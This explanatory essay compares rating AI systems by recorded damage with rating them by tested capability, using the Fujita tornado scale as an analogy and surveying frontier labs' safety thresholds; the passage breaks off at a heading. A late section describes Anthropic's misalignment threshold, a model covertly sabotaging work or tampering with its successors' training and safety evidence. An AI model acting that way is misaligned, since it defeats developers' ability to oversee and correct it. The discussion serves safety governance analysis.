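# Rating AI systems by observed damage or by capability

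## What does it mean to rate AI by damage or by capability?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, sort their models into risk tiers. A model in a higher tier needs stronger safeguards before the company releases it, and sometimes before the company continues developing it. Most companies assign tiers by capability. Testers try to find out, usually before release, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. A rating could instead depend on damage, meaning the harm people have already suffered because of a system. Meteorologists use the Fujita scale to rate tornadoes this way, by the damage they cause.

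The two methods can rank the same two systems in opposite order. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model that the company said could cause serious damage through its cybersecurity skill if it had no safeguards. Anthropic therefore added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a less capable model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards whatever the request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

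Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused harm with a capability that many other AI systems have. Around New Year 2026, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attributes the general rise in "nudification" to widely accessible open models and to commercial providers without effective safeguards.

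Rating by capability puts Fable 5 in a higher tier than Grok, but rating by damage reverses the order for as long as Fable 5's safeguards hold.

### How capability, exposure and safeguards produce harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capability as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Exposure covers how many people use a system, who they are and what access they have. A safeguard lowers the chance or size of harm without necessarily changing what the model can do. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, do not change the model's hacking skill. Harm is the injury, loss or distress itself. Risk combines the probability and severity of a harm that may not happen.

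The arithmetic that joins these is short. For any one route to harm, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that each success does. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, add up the routes, and adjust for exposure with a multiplier that depends on how the company releases the model. Access through a public programming interface counts as 1. Restricted access counts as less. A model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download may count as more than 1, because people can copy it, retrain it and strip out its protections.

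Suppose people try to use two AI systems for fraud, and none of this fraud would have happened without these systems. One is a strong model with strict safeguards, and the other is a weak model in a popular app with no safeguards.

| | Strong, guarded model | Weak model in a popular app |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share that safeguards let through | 1 in 1,000 | all |
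| Chance that such an attempt succeeds | 50% | 1% |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss per year | $500,000 | $50 million |

In this example, capability affects the chance of success and the size of each loss, exposure affects the number of attempts, and safeguards affect the share that gets through. The app does a hundred times as much damage as the strong model. But the strong model's loss record of $500,000 doesn't show that its expected loss would rise to $500 million a year, ten times the app's, if its safeguards were switched off and nothing else changed.

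*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. Recorded damage is evidence about residual risk. Capability tests are mainly evidence about inherent risk, and only about part of it, because they involve no real attackers or customers.

Two of Anthropic's products have the same underlying capability but different levels of residual risk. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model's capabilities would give the same result for both, so to tell the products apart, an assessor has to look at their safeguards and who has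 access.

### Frontier safety policies and what a tier triggers

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for judging the severe risks of its most capable models and choosing safeguards. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve such policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. A threshold is a condition set in advance that triggers closer assessment or stronger safeguards when a model meets it. A risk tier is the level between two thresholds.

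The typical rule is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an if-then commitment. If testers find that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer tightens security (largely to prevent theft of the model's weights), restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. The developer may have to stop work altogether if a model reaches a high enough tier. In the version of Meta's policy that the same report tabulates, the company may release a moderate-tier model with suitable protections, must hold back a high-tier model, and must stop developing a critical-tier model.

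Companies sometimes apply heavier safeguards before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Several developers did this as a precaution in 2025 because they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model had crossed one.

Most of these tiers concern severe harm only. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites OpenAI's definition of severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Grok's three million degrading images fall far below that threshold, and only a minority of company policies cover such matters as child sexual exploitation. The tiers were arguably never meant for Grok's images, which partly answers the puzzle. But this leaves harm made up of millions of small incidents without a rating, even though the total can be large. In the example of the imaginary fraud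 app, thefts of $500 each added up to $50 million.

### Four kinds of threshold, and a fifth

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes thresholds by whether they measure compute, capability, risk or outcomes.

A compute threshold classifies AI models by the number of calculations used to train them. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Compute is easy to measure and forecast, but a small model can have harmful capabilities and a large one may have only benign ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and advises against using it to decide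 whether a model may be released.

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for this capability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the result doesn't account for how people will use the system after release.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the estimated probability and size of a harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit of this form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Society would have to choose X and Y. Nobody can yet reliably estimate whether a model stays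 within such a limit, because frontier AI lacks aviation's long accident records and well-understood ways of failing.

Setting an outcome-based threshold means choosing an intolerable outcome and then identifying the scenarios that could cause it. The Forum takes the idea from Meta's policy, where one such outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Assessors then ask whether the model would uniquely enable one of the scenarios, for instance by letting a small group carry out complex laboratory procedures it could not otherwise manage.

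In practice, the same threshold can be given both labels. Anterola and colleagues class Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks as outcome-based, because it refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", and OpenAI's as capability-based. They point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Yet Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and METR counts both companies among the nine with capability thresholds. Some wordings also leave unclear what testers should rate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a model that can automate attacks on hardened targets, where it is unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert.

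These thresholds all concern harm that might happen. Compute is a proxy for capability, capability is a proxy for risk, and the risks and outcomes are still only possibilities. A damage-based threshold, which is not on the Forum's list, concerns harm that has happened and been recorded. Such a rule might require a company to strengthen an app's safeguards once verified fraud losses through the app pass $10 million in a year.

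### Possible harm and recorded harm

Outcome-based and damage-based thresholds are easy to confuse because both name a harm. Two laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, can illustrate the difference. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, both define catastrophic risk by a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. If an outcome-based threshold used these figures, a model would cross it once assessors concluded that it could make such an event possible, even if it never hurt anyone. A model would cross a damage-based threshold with the same figures only after the actual casualties or damage exceeded them, which could happen even if it had passed all its tests.

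A threshold can use past losses in its calculation and still be based on possible harm rather than observed damage. Anterola and colleagues base their model of cyber risk on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, but they use that estimate to calculate the harm that a new AI model would be expected to add.

Their sources also show that recorded harm can fall far short of actual harm. The FBI's complaint centre logged $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. The comparison is loose, since the global estimate covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. Still, Anterola and colleagues rightly treat the FBI's number as a lower bound, because many victims never report their losses. Records of AI harm have a similar limit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts types of harm using the OECD's AI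 Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws its data from incidents that the media reported.

Damage-based ratings also depend on which events count as incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, or caused far less than it could have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* in one place uses "incident reporting" for cases where AI has caused direct or indirect harm, but its glossary applies the term to cases where a system failed or someone misused it "in a potentially harmful way". A damage-based threshold that used the glossary's definition would count some events that caused no harm.

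### Three uses of a rating

Whether Fable 5 or Grok should be rated higher depends on what the rating is for. People want ratings for at least three purposes: to warn, to choose safeguards, and to assign responsibility after damage occurs.

A warning has to come before the harm. Tests of Fable 5's underlying model could provide one, but a loss record could not, because none existed on the day of release. Recorded damage can still warn of worse harm later. Koessler and colleagues list near misses and small-scale harm among the data that can help identify which capabilities would carry unacceptable risk.

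Choosing safeguards takes some knowledge of how the harm comes about. Anthropic used capability tests to decide which fields to guard, and it guarded them broadly, sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model even though many were harmless. This is a drawback of working from capability. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds which ignore likelihood can be too restrictive, since malicious people may have no access to the model and society may have improved its defences. With Grok, the damage showed where protection was missing. A post from the chatbot's account mentioned "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. X restricted the feature on 14 January, after the images had been made.

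A capability rating alone is nearly useless for assigning responsibility. Many models can alter a photograph, so showing that a given model can do it does not establish who made a particular picture or what the company had done to prevent it. A damage record helps if it traces the harm to a specific system, as a count of Grok's posts does, unlike a worldwide estimate of cybercrime. But capability evidence can help show what the company knew, because a developer whose own tests had revealed the danger before release would find it hard to claim the harm was unexpected.

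## How does the Fujita scale work, and where does it mislead?

Ted Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, rated tornadoes by their damage because hardly anyone could measure the wind inside one. Fujita (1971) pointed out in *Proposed Characterization of Tornadoes and Hurricanes by Area and Intensity* that even in the American Midwest, where tornadoes are most frequent, a fixed spot could expect one only about once a century. A wind recorder would therefore almost never be in the right place. Most recorders were also not designed for winds above 150 mph and would probably not have survived much faster ones.

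Investigators could estimate a tornado's wind speed afterwards from film of the funnel, marks on the ground or the way a structure had failed, but a careful estimate took weeks. Fujita wanted to classify hundreds of tornadoes, including old ones known only from written descriptions, so he used a faster, less precise method. He thought a trained person could look at the wreckage, or an aerial photograph of it, and within seconds place the wind speed in a band 30 to 50 mph wide.

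### From wreckage to wind speed

Fujita numbered the bands F0 to F5. The wind speed at the bottom of each band comes from the formula

V = 6.30 × (F + 2)^1.5 metres per second

The formula puts the start of F5 at 6.30 × (5 + 2)^1.5, which is 116.7 metres per second, or 261 mph. Replacing the 5 with 6 gives the speed at which F5 ends, about 142 metres per second. *Fujita scale*, an entry in the American Meteorological Society's glossary, lists the same range for F5, 117 to 142 metres per second.

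Fujita chose this curve without any measurements from inside a tornado. He wanted F1 to match force 12 on the Beaufort scale, where hurricane winds begin, and F12 to match the speed of sound, and he examined about 20 formulas before choosing one. The power of 1.5 makes the bands wider as the wind gets faster, so that winds in each band leave visibly different damage. He then wrote a description of typical damage for each band, using photographs and other people's estimates of tornado winds. A surveyor therefore judges which description fits the wreckage rather than calculating a wind speed from it, and the formula only gives the speeds assigned to that band.

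Engineers came to think the wind speeds assigned to the F ratings were too high. *Where Have the EF5s Gone?* (Lyza, Brooks and Krocak, 2025) describes several of their investigations. After an F5 tornado in Jefferson County, Alabama, in 1998, engineers concluded that winds of no more than 114 to 150 mph could have done the damage, far below the 261 mph at which F5 begins. In La Plata, Maryland, in 2002, surveyors raised a tornado's rating from F4 to F5, then lowered it again because a structural engineer found serious flaws in all the buildings used to justify the F5 rating. Many were homes that were poorly attached to their foundations or not attached at all.

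### One house on the Enhanced Fujita scale

In February 2007 the US National Weather Service replaced Fujita's scale with the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which accounts for how well the destroyed structures were built. It keeps six categories but assigns lower wind speeds to the highest ones.

| Category | Fujita scale, 1971 (mph) | Enhanced Fujita scale, 2007 (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40–72 | 65–85 |
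| 1 | 73–112 | 86–110 |
| 2 | 113–157 | 111–135 |
| 3 | 158–206 | 136–165 |
| 4 | 207–260 | 166–200 |
| 5 | 261–318 | over 200 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Fujita used the average speed over a quarter mile of wind and the newer scale uses three-second gusts.

For example, a tornado destroyed a farmstead near Enderlin, North Dakota, on 20 June 2025. The National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) describes what experts concluded from the damage.

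1. The surveyor picks a damage indicator, meaning a type of building, structure or tree. There are 28. A farmhouse belongs under number 2, one- and two-family homes. A small barn has a separate indicator, because a much weaker wind can flatten it.
2. The surveyor picks a degree of damage. For homes the list runs from 1, the first visible damage, to 10, a slab swept clean. The experts judged that the tornado had completely destroyed the farmstead and swept its foundation clean, which corresponds to degree 10.
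3. The surveyor reads off a wind speed. Degree 10 has an expected value of 200 mph for a house of typical construction, with a lower bound of 165 and an upper bound of 220. The farmstead lacked proper anchoring, so a weaker wind could have carried it off, and the estimate has to move down from 200 towards 165.
4. The surveyor converts the speed into a category. A speed of 200 mph is the very top of EF4, and 165 is the top of EF3. The Weather Service gave no figure for the farmstead but noted that the poor anchoring would limit the rating there.

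A sturdier house can get the same category with less damage. The Storm Prediction Center's *The Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF Scale)* gives the example of a typical brick-veneer house that has lost most of its ground-floor walls. This damage is degree 8, with an expected wind of 152 mph, which corresponds to EF3.

Surveyors repeat this along the tornado's path, and the most severe damage they can defend largely determines the rating. The committee that designed the enhanced scale asked them to rely on more than one structure where they could. The scale's wind speeds are pooled expert judgements, so it made the guesswork more consistent but did not remove it.

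### When nothing in the path can register the wind

A tornado that crosses open fields may leave nothing to survey. The National Weather Service now rates such a tornado EFU, for unknown. It gave that rating to three of the six tornadoes that touched down in south-east Illinois on 19 February 2026 (National Weather Service, 2026). In earlier years it rated some unsurveyed tornadoes zero by default, as if the lack of evidence showed that they were weak.

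Sometimes there is other evidence of a tornado's strength, but the rules exclude it. On 31 May 2013, a mobile radar near El Reno, Oklahoma, measured winds of around 300 mph in the widest tornado on record. The Weather Service first rated the tornado EF5, then cut the rating to EF3 later that year because surveyors had found no damage that supported a higher rating. Its guidance now forbids using mobile radar in a final rating. Practice was looser in 2011, when surveyors rated another tornado near the same town EF5 based on a damaged oil rig and radar data, without any of the standard signs of EF5 damage.

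El Reno was an extreme case of a common error. *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate* (Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues, 2021) reports the peak winds of 120 tornadoes, measured at close range by truck-mounted radars on the US Plains between 1995 and 2006. All came from supercells, which are large rotating thunderstorms. The team found official ratings for 82 of the tornadoes, and these were on average 1.2 to 1.5 categories too low, or about 20 metres per second (45 mph). Surveyors had put 7% of the 82 in the top two categories, but radar showed winds that strong in 20 to 25% of all the tornadoes measured, depending on how the team filtered its readings.

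Some of this gap has ordinary causes. Radar measured EF4-strength winds in one Nebraska tornado that was officially rated 0, possibly because nobody had surveyed the damage in detail. But leaving out the tornadoes rated 0 barely narrowed the gap, to 19 metres per second for the other 45. The Plains also have few buildings, and Wurman and colleagues expect less underrating in more densely populated regions. The radar may also have overstated some winds, since it picked up gusts of under a second, which may be too short to wreck a building. Most readings came from more than 60 metres up, but this probably did not inflate them, because tornado winds seem to stay constant or weaken slightly above the lowest 10 metres.

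A later study led by Lyza partly answers the point about empty country. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?* explains that the study used the national network of fixed radars, so the researchers could include the south-eastern states. According to Lyza and colleagues, the results indicate that the enhanced scale probably underestimates the winds of strong tornadoes regardless of the type or number of things they hit.

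Engineers found Fujita's wind speeds too high, while radar shows that the ratings are too low. These findings are compatible because the engineers were estimating the least wind that could explain the damage, and the radar measured the actual wind. If a house is destroyed at 130 mph, its remains show that the wind reached 130, but a 250 mph wind might have left much the same bare slab. Damage of this kind gives a lower bound on wind speed. The bound is loosest for the most violent tornadoes, because few buildings stand long enough for the damage from a 200 mph wind to differ from that of a 300 mph one.

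### Twelve years without an EF5

After a tornado struck Moore, Oklahoma, on 20 May 2013, the United States went twelve years without another EF5. Lyza and colleagues calculated how unlikely such a gap was. Between 1880 and 2013, 56% of calendar years had no tornado in the top category. If years are independent, the chance of ten such years in a row is 0.56^10, or about 0.3%.

They trace most of the gap to how the scales rate damage to houses. On Fujita's scale, a well-built house swept off its foundation meant F5. On the enhanced scale, the same damage has an expected wind speed of 200 mph, and EF5 starts at 201. The committee's calculations had put the boundary at 200, but rounding the categories to steps of 5 mph moved it up by one. Read strictly, the scale now lets a house's destruction count as EF5 only if the house exceeded the building code. Only four of the 28 indicators have an expected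 wind speed anywhere in the EF5 range: large shopping malls, mid-rise buildings, high-rise buildings and institutional buildings, which tornadoes on the Plains don't often hit.

Surveyors also became stricter. They rated the 2011 tornado at Hackleburg, Alabama, EF5 after it swept away dozens of homes, although the records explicitly describe only one of them as anchored to its foundation. They also considered how far it threw vehicles and the long rows of debris it left.

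To test the explanation, Lyza and colleagues identified fifteen "EF5 candidates", tornadoes rated EF4 with estimated winds of 190 to 200 mph. Counting these as EF5s would bring the share of years without a top-category tornado to 55.6% for 1880 to 2023, almost exactly the rate before the gap. The match is good evidence that the rating practice changed rather than the tornadoes themselves, but it can't show that any particular candidate deserved an EF5. Adding the candidates also makes EF5s a larger share of all but the weakest tornadoes than F5s were in the decades before 2007, though that excess comes from a single outbreak in April 2011.

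The Enderlin tornado ended the gap in EF5 ratings. The Weather Service first assessed it as high-end EF3, and surveyors lacked the standard indicators to go higher. But the tornado had derailed 33 rail cars and thrown an empty tanker weighing about 72,000 pounds 145 metres from the track. Rail cars are not among the scale's 28 indicators. Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* (2025) recounts that researchers in Canada had published a method for estimating wind from the flight of heavy, compact objects, and had found that throwing one more than 50 metres generally takes EF5 winds. With their help, the Weather Service put the wind at more than 210 mph and announced the EF5 rating on 6 October, 108 days after the storm. Without the train, the swept farmstead and stripped trees might have left Enderlin as only a candidate for EF5, or lower.

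### What the rating is for

A rating that takes 108 days comes too late to warn anyone. Even a preliminary rating generally takes a few days, according to FOX 9's *How new research led to North Dakota tornado's EF5 upgrade*. Forecasters issue warnings from other evidence, mainly radar signs of rotation and reports from trained spotters. The University of Chicago's *The Fujita Scale, explained* advises people in a warning zone to take shelter immediately, without waiting for a rating.

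Damage surveys later help people decide how strongly to build. ENR's *Tornado Resistant Building Design Premieres in ASCE 7-22* (2021) reports that a US government institute began work on a design standard for tornado resistance after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, and that the national standard for building loads gained its first chapter on tornadoes ten years later. Errors in the ratings can carry over into such standards. Wurman and colleagues caution that the standards may have to become stricter, because the winds are stronger than the damage record suggests.

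Seismologists have less of this problem because they use two measures. Magnitude describes the size of an earthquake at its source. The modern version is calculated from the seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of the fault that slipped and the average distance it moved. Each whole step of magnitude means roughly 32 times as much energy. Intensity describes the effects of the shaking at a particular place, on a scale from I to XII. An earthquake has one magnitude, but its intensity varies from place to place with distance and the type of ground.

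Ranking earthquakes by the energy they release can give the opposite order from ranking them by deaths, so neither measure can be inferred from the other. In 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 in Chile released about 500 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.0 in Haiti. The Chilean earthquake killed about 500 people. The Haitian one killed more than 100,000, because it struck close to a crowded city of weak buildings.

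The Fujita scale mixes intensity with magnitude. Surveyors observe the effect on one building, which is the kind of evidence used for an intensity, but they report a wind speed for the whole tornado, which is closer to a magnitude. Some meteorologists would like to separate the two. *Dynamical Analysis and Visualization of Tornadoes Time Series* describes an "atmospheric moment", which Schielicke and Névir modelled on the seismic moment. In *Advances in Development of the ASCE/SEI/AMS Standard for Wind Speed Estimation*, Wurman, Levitan and colleagues describe a planned standard that would cover direct measurements, including radar, as well as damage.

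### How far the comparison with AI holds

Although the Fujita scale is known as a damage scale, surveyors use damage to estimate a tornado's wind speed, not to measure the total harm it did. The Moore tornado killed 24 people and the Enderlin tornado killed three, but both are rated EF5. Lyza and colleagues raise the possibility of rating total impact instead, which they call perhaps the most radical option. A "Fujita scale for AI" could therefore mean either inferring a model's capability from the harm it has caused or rating the harm itself.

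Inferring an AI system's capability from the harm it has done looks like a bad idea. Fujita estimated wind speed from damage because he had no better instrument, but AI developers can give a model a hacking task before release and see whether it succeeds. Harm would be a very poor substitute for such tests, since Grok did a great deal of it with a common capability and Claude Fable 5 had done none when it was released. However, if testers fail to bring out a model's best performance, their result is only a lower bound, as is a wind speed estimated from a wrecked house.

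Even with good capability tests, harm is worth rating for its own sake, because a capability test doesn't measure who uses a system or whether its safeguards work. A tornado surveyor has to correct for a building's poor anchoring to estimate the wind's strength, but a missing safeguard is part of what a damage scale for AI products should measure. Such a scale should reflect X's failure to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs.

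Another difference is that a tornado is gone before anyone rates it, so its rating can't protect the next town. An AI system usually stays in service after causing harm, with the same weakness available to the next user. A record of that harm can therefore guide decisions about the system that caused it, which strengthens the case for keeping such records. Waiting for the record is also more dangerous, since many people can exploit the same fault at once (a later section covers the delay).

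Copying and modification weaken the case for rating an AI system by its damage record. A company can retrain a model, change its filters or connect it to new tools within weeks, and the old record then describes a different product. If the company has published the weights, other people can run altered copies without its knowledge. An assessor would have to decide how much of the original model's record applies to each version, a problem that tornado surveyors don't have. A clean record is especially hard to carry over to a modified model. A model that did no harm behind strict safeguards is like a tornado that crossed empty fields, and if someone removes the safeguards, the assessor should record its expected damage as unknown rather than zero.

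A damage scale also needs many events to rate. The United States has about 1,200 tornadoes a year, and researchers have estimated ratings for the significant ones back to 1880. This record let Lyza and colleagues notice that tornadoes had stopped receiving the top rating and work out why. The highest AI tiers concern events that would kill thousands of people, and we should hope there are never enough of those to calibrate a scale. A damage rating would therefore have almost no data on the gravest harms. This is much less of a problem for frequent, smaller harms such as fraud or abusive images.

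Finally, an AI company, unlike a tornado, reacts to its rating. A bad rating could lead the company to repair a fault in its system, whereas builders can't change the wind and can only respond to tornado damage by strengthening houses. The company might also respond by making harm harder to see, for example by keeping poor logs or defining incidents narrowly. The Weather Service has no such motive when it surveys wreckage, because it didn't cause the damage. An AI company often holds the best evidence of what its product did, so a damage rating would be only as reliable as outsiders' access to that evidence.

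## How do frontier AI companies set capability thresholds?

Tornado surveyors have to wait for the damage, but an AI company can look for a dangerous ability before it releases a model. The company chooses which ability to look for by working backwards from a harm it wants to prevent. It describes who might cause the harm and how, which is called a threat model, and then makes the ability that would make the harm much easier its threshold. Testers check new models against the threshold, and someone has to judge what the results mean. If a model has crossed the threshold, or may have, the company adds safeguards and decides whether to release it.

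Thresholds for biological weapons illustrate these steps well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released models that they could not confidently place below them.

### From a threat model to a threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate thresholds for two kinds of help a model could give attackers. A science graduate might need a model to explain how to make a weapon that other people have made before. A well-funded team might manage that alone but lack the rare specialist who could design a new one.

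A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, perhaps a few hundred such experts worldwide, and weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

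Companies also need a baseline for measuring how much a model helps people build weapons. For its higher threshold, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's is a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021. A fixed past baseline matters because companies release models often. If testers compared each model only with the one before, many small improvements could make weapons much easier to build without any single model appearing to help much.

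According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets capability thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimal set of capabilities it would need to do so. A model without those capabilities should be unable to contribute substantially to the harm, so Google treats it as an acceptable risk.

Companies can change a threshold when their threat model changes. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The current threshold for new weapons refers instead to a well-resourced team, and Anthropic reworded it in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

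### Testing for an ability nobody can safely demonstrate

The direct test of the lower threshold would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so testers use substitutes. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers many, including virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders, and probing by experts.

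The closest substitute was an uplift trial, in which some participants used a model to help them plan how to acquire a bioweapon and others used only the internet. Plans written with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only plans, and plans written with the weaker Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high. This is better evidence than a quiz because it measures what the model adds to a person's own efforts. But the trial did not show whether participants could have carried out their plans in a laboratory.

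Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A model may fail a task in a single chat but succeed when it has search tools, several attempts and more time to reason. Google therefore tries to test its models with the software tools and extra computing power that an attacker might use. It acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than its own assessors do. It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, meant to identify a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

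It is hard to say how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer and set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. The company dropped both figures in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. It now asks testers to match the effort they would expect from real adversaries, which is more sensible but much harder for outsiders to check.

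Testing every version of a model in full would be slow, so companies also have to choose when to test. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for release.

### From test results to a release

Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4's result in the uplift trial, 1.7 times, was low enough to rule out the lower weapons threshold, but that Opus 4's result, 2.5 times, was not. The company published little about why it chose its cut-off or why a low score should rule out the worst scenarios.

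Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It called this decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties, and stronger security for the model's weights.

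The threat model can shape the safeguards as well as the threshold. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach when it released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate websites and other software, in July 2025. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how the company mapped the ways a person might misuse the assistant. OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained work with an AI system. It therefore looked for patterns of malicious use over time, and for the steps where AI help would be most dangerous, instead of trying to block every worrying question.

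Company insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Google gives the decision to an "appropriate governance function" within the company.

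Google tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI, but its rules for releasing models partly undo that fixed baseline. Managers deciding whether to release a model may consider whether a rival has already published an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. If one has, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. That can be true of each release even while the total danger grows.

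### Three policies compared

The three companies divide biological and related risks into tiers in different ways.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon | Ability to replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need for a new kind of weapon |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: help for an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or ability to complete the whole process without people |
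| Google | Tracked: help for people with low to medium resources that could lead to significant but not severe harm | Critical: help for the same people that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI separate their tiers mainly by the novelty of the weapon and the skill of the user, while Google uses the amount of harm. A model that helped a novice make a known pathogen might reach only the lower tier at Anthropic or OpenAI, but the higher tier at Google if the likely harm was large enough. Tier names are therefore unreliable for comparing models from different companies.

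#### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Since version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest at the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could reliably jailbreak the model or use stolen weights to do catastrophic harm. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

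Anthropic says it made the split because one developer cannot control the total risk. If a careful company paused and its rivals did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

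This is much weaker than Anthropic's original promise. The first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The argument about rivals has some force, but it weakens the threshold, because a model can now cross it without Anthropic having to meet the standard that the company itself recommends.

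Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting autonomously and covertly. A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successors' training or with evidence about their safety.

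Reliance and access are forms of exposure rather than capability, so Anthropic labels its list "capability or usage" thresholds. The same model could fall below the misalignment threshold when it helps with homework but above it when it works as an engineer with access to the company's training systems. Another threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, depends partly on the observed or expected pace of progress.

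#### OpenAI's High and Critical

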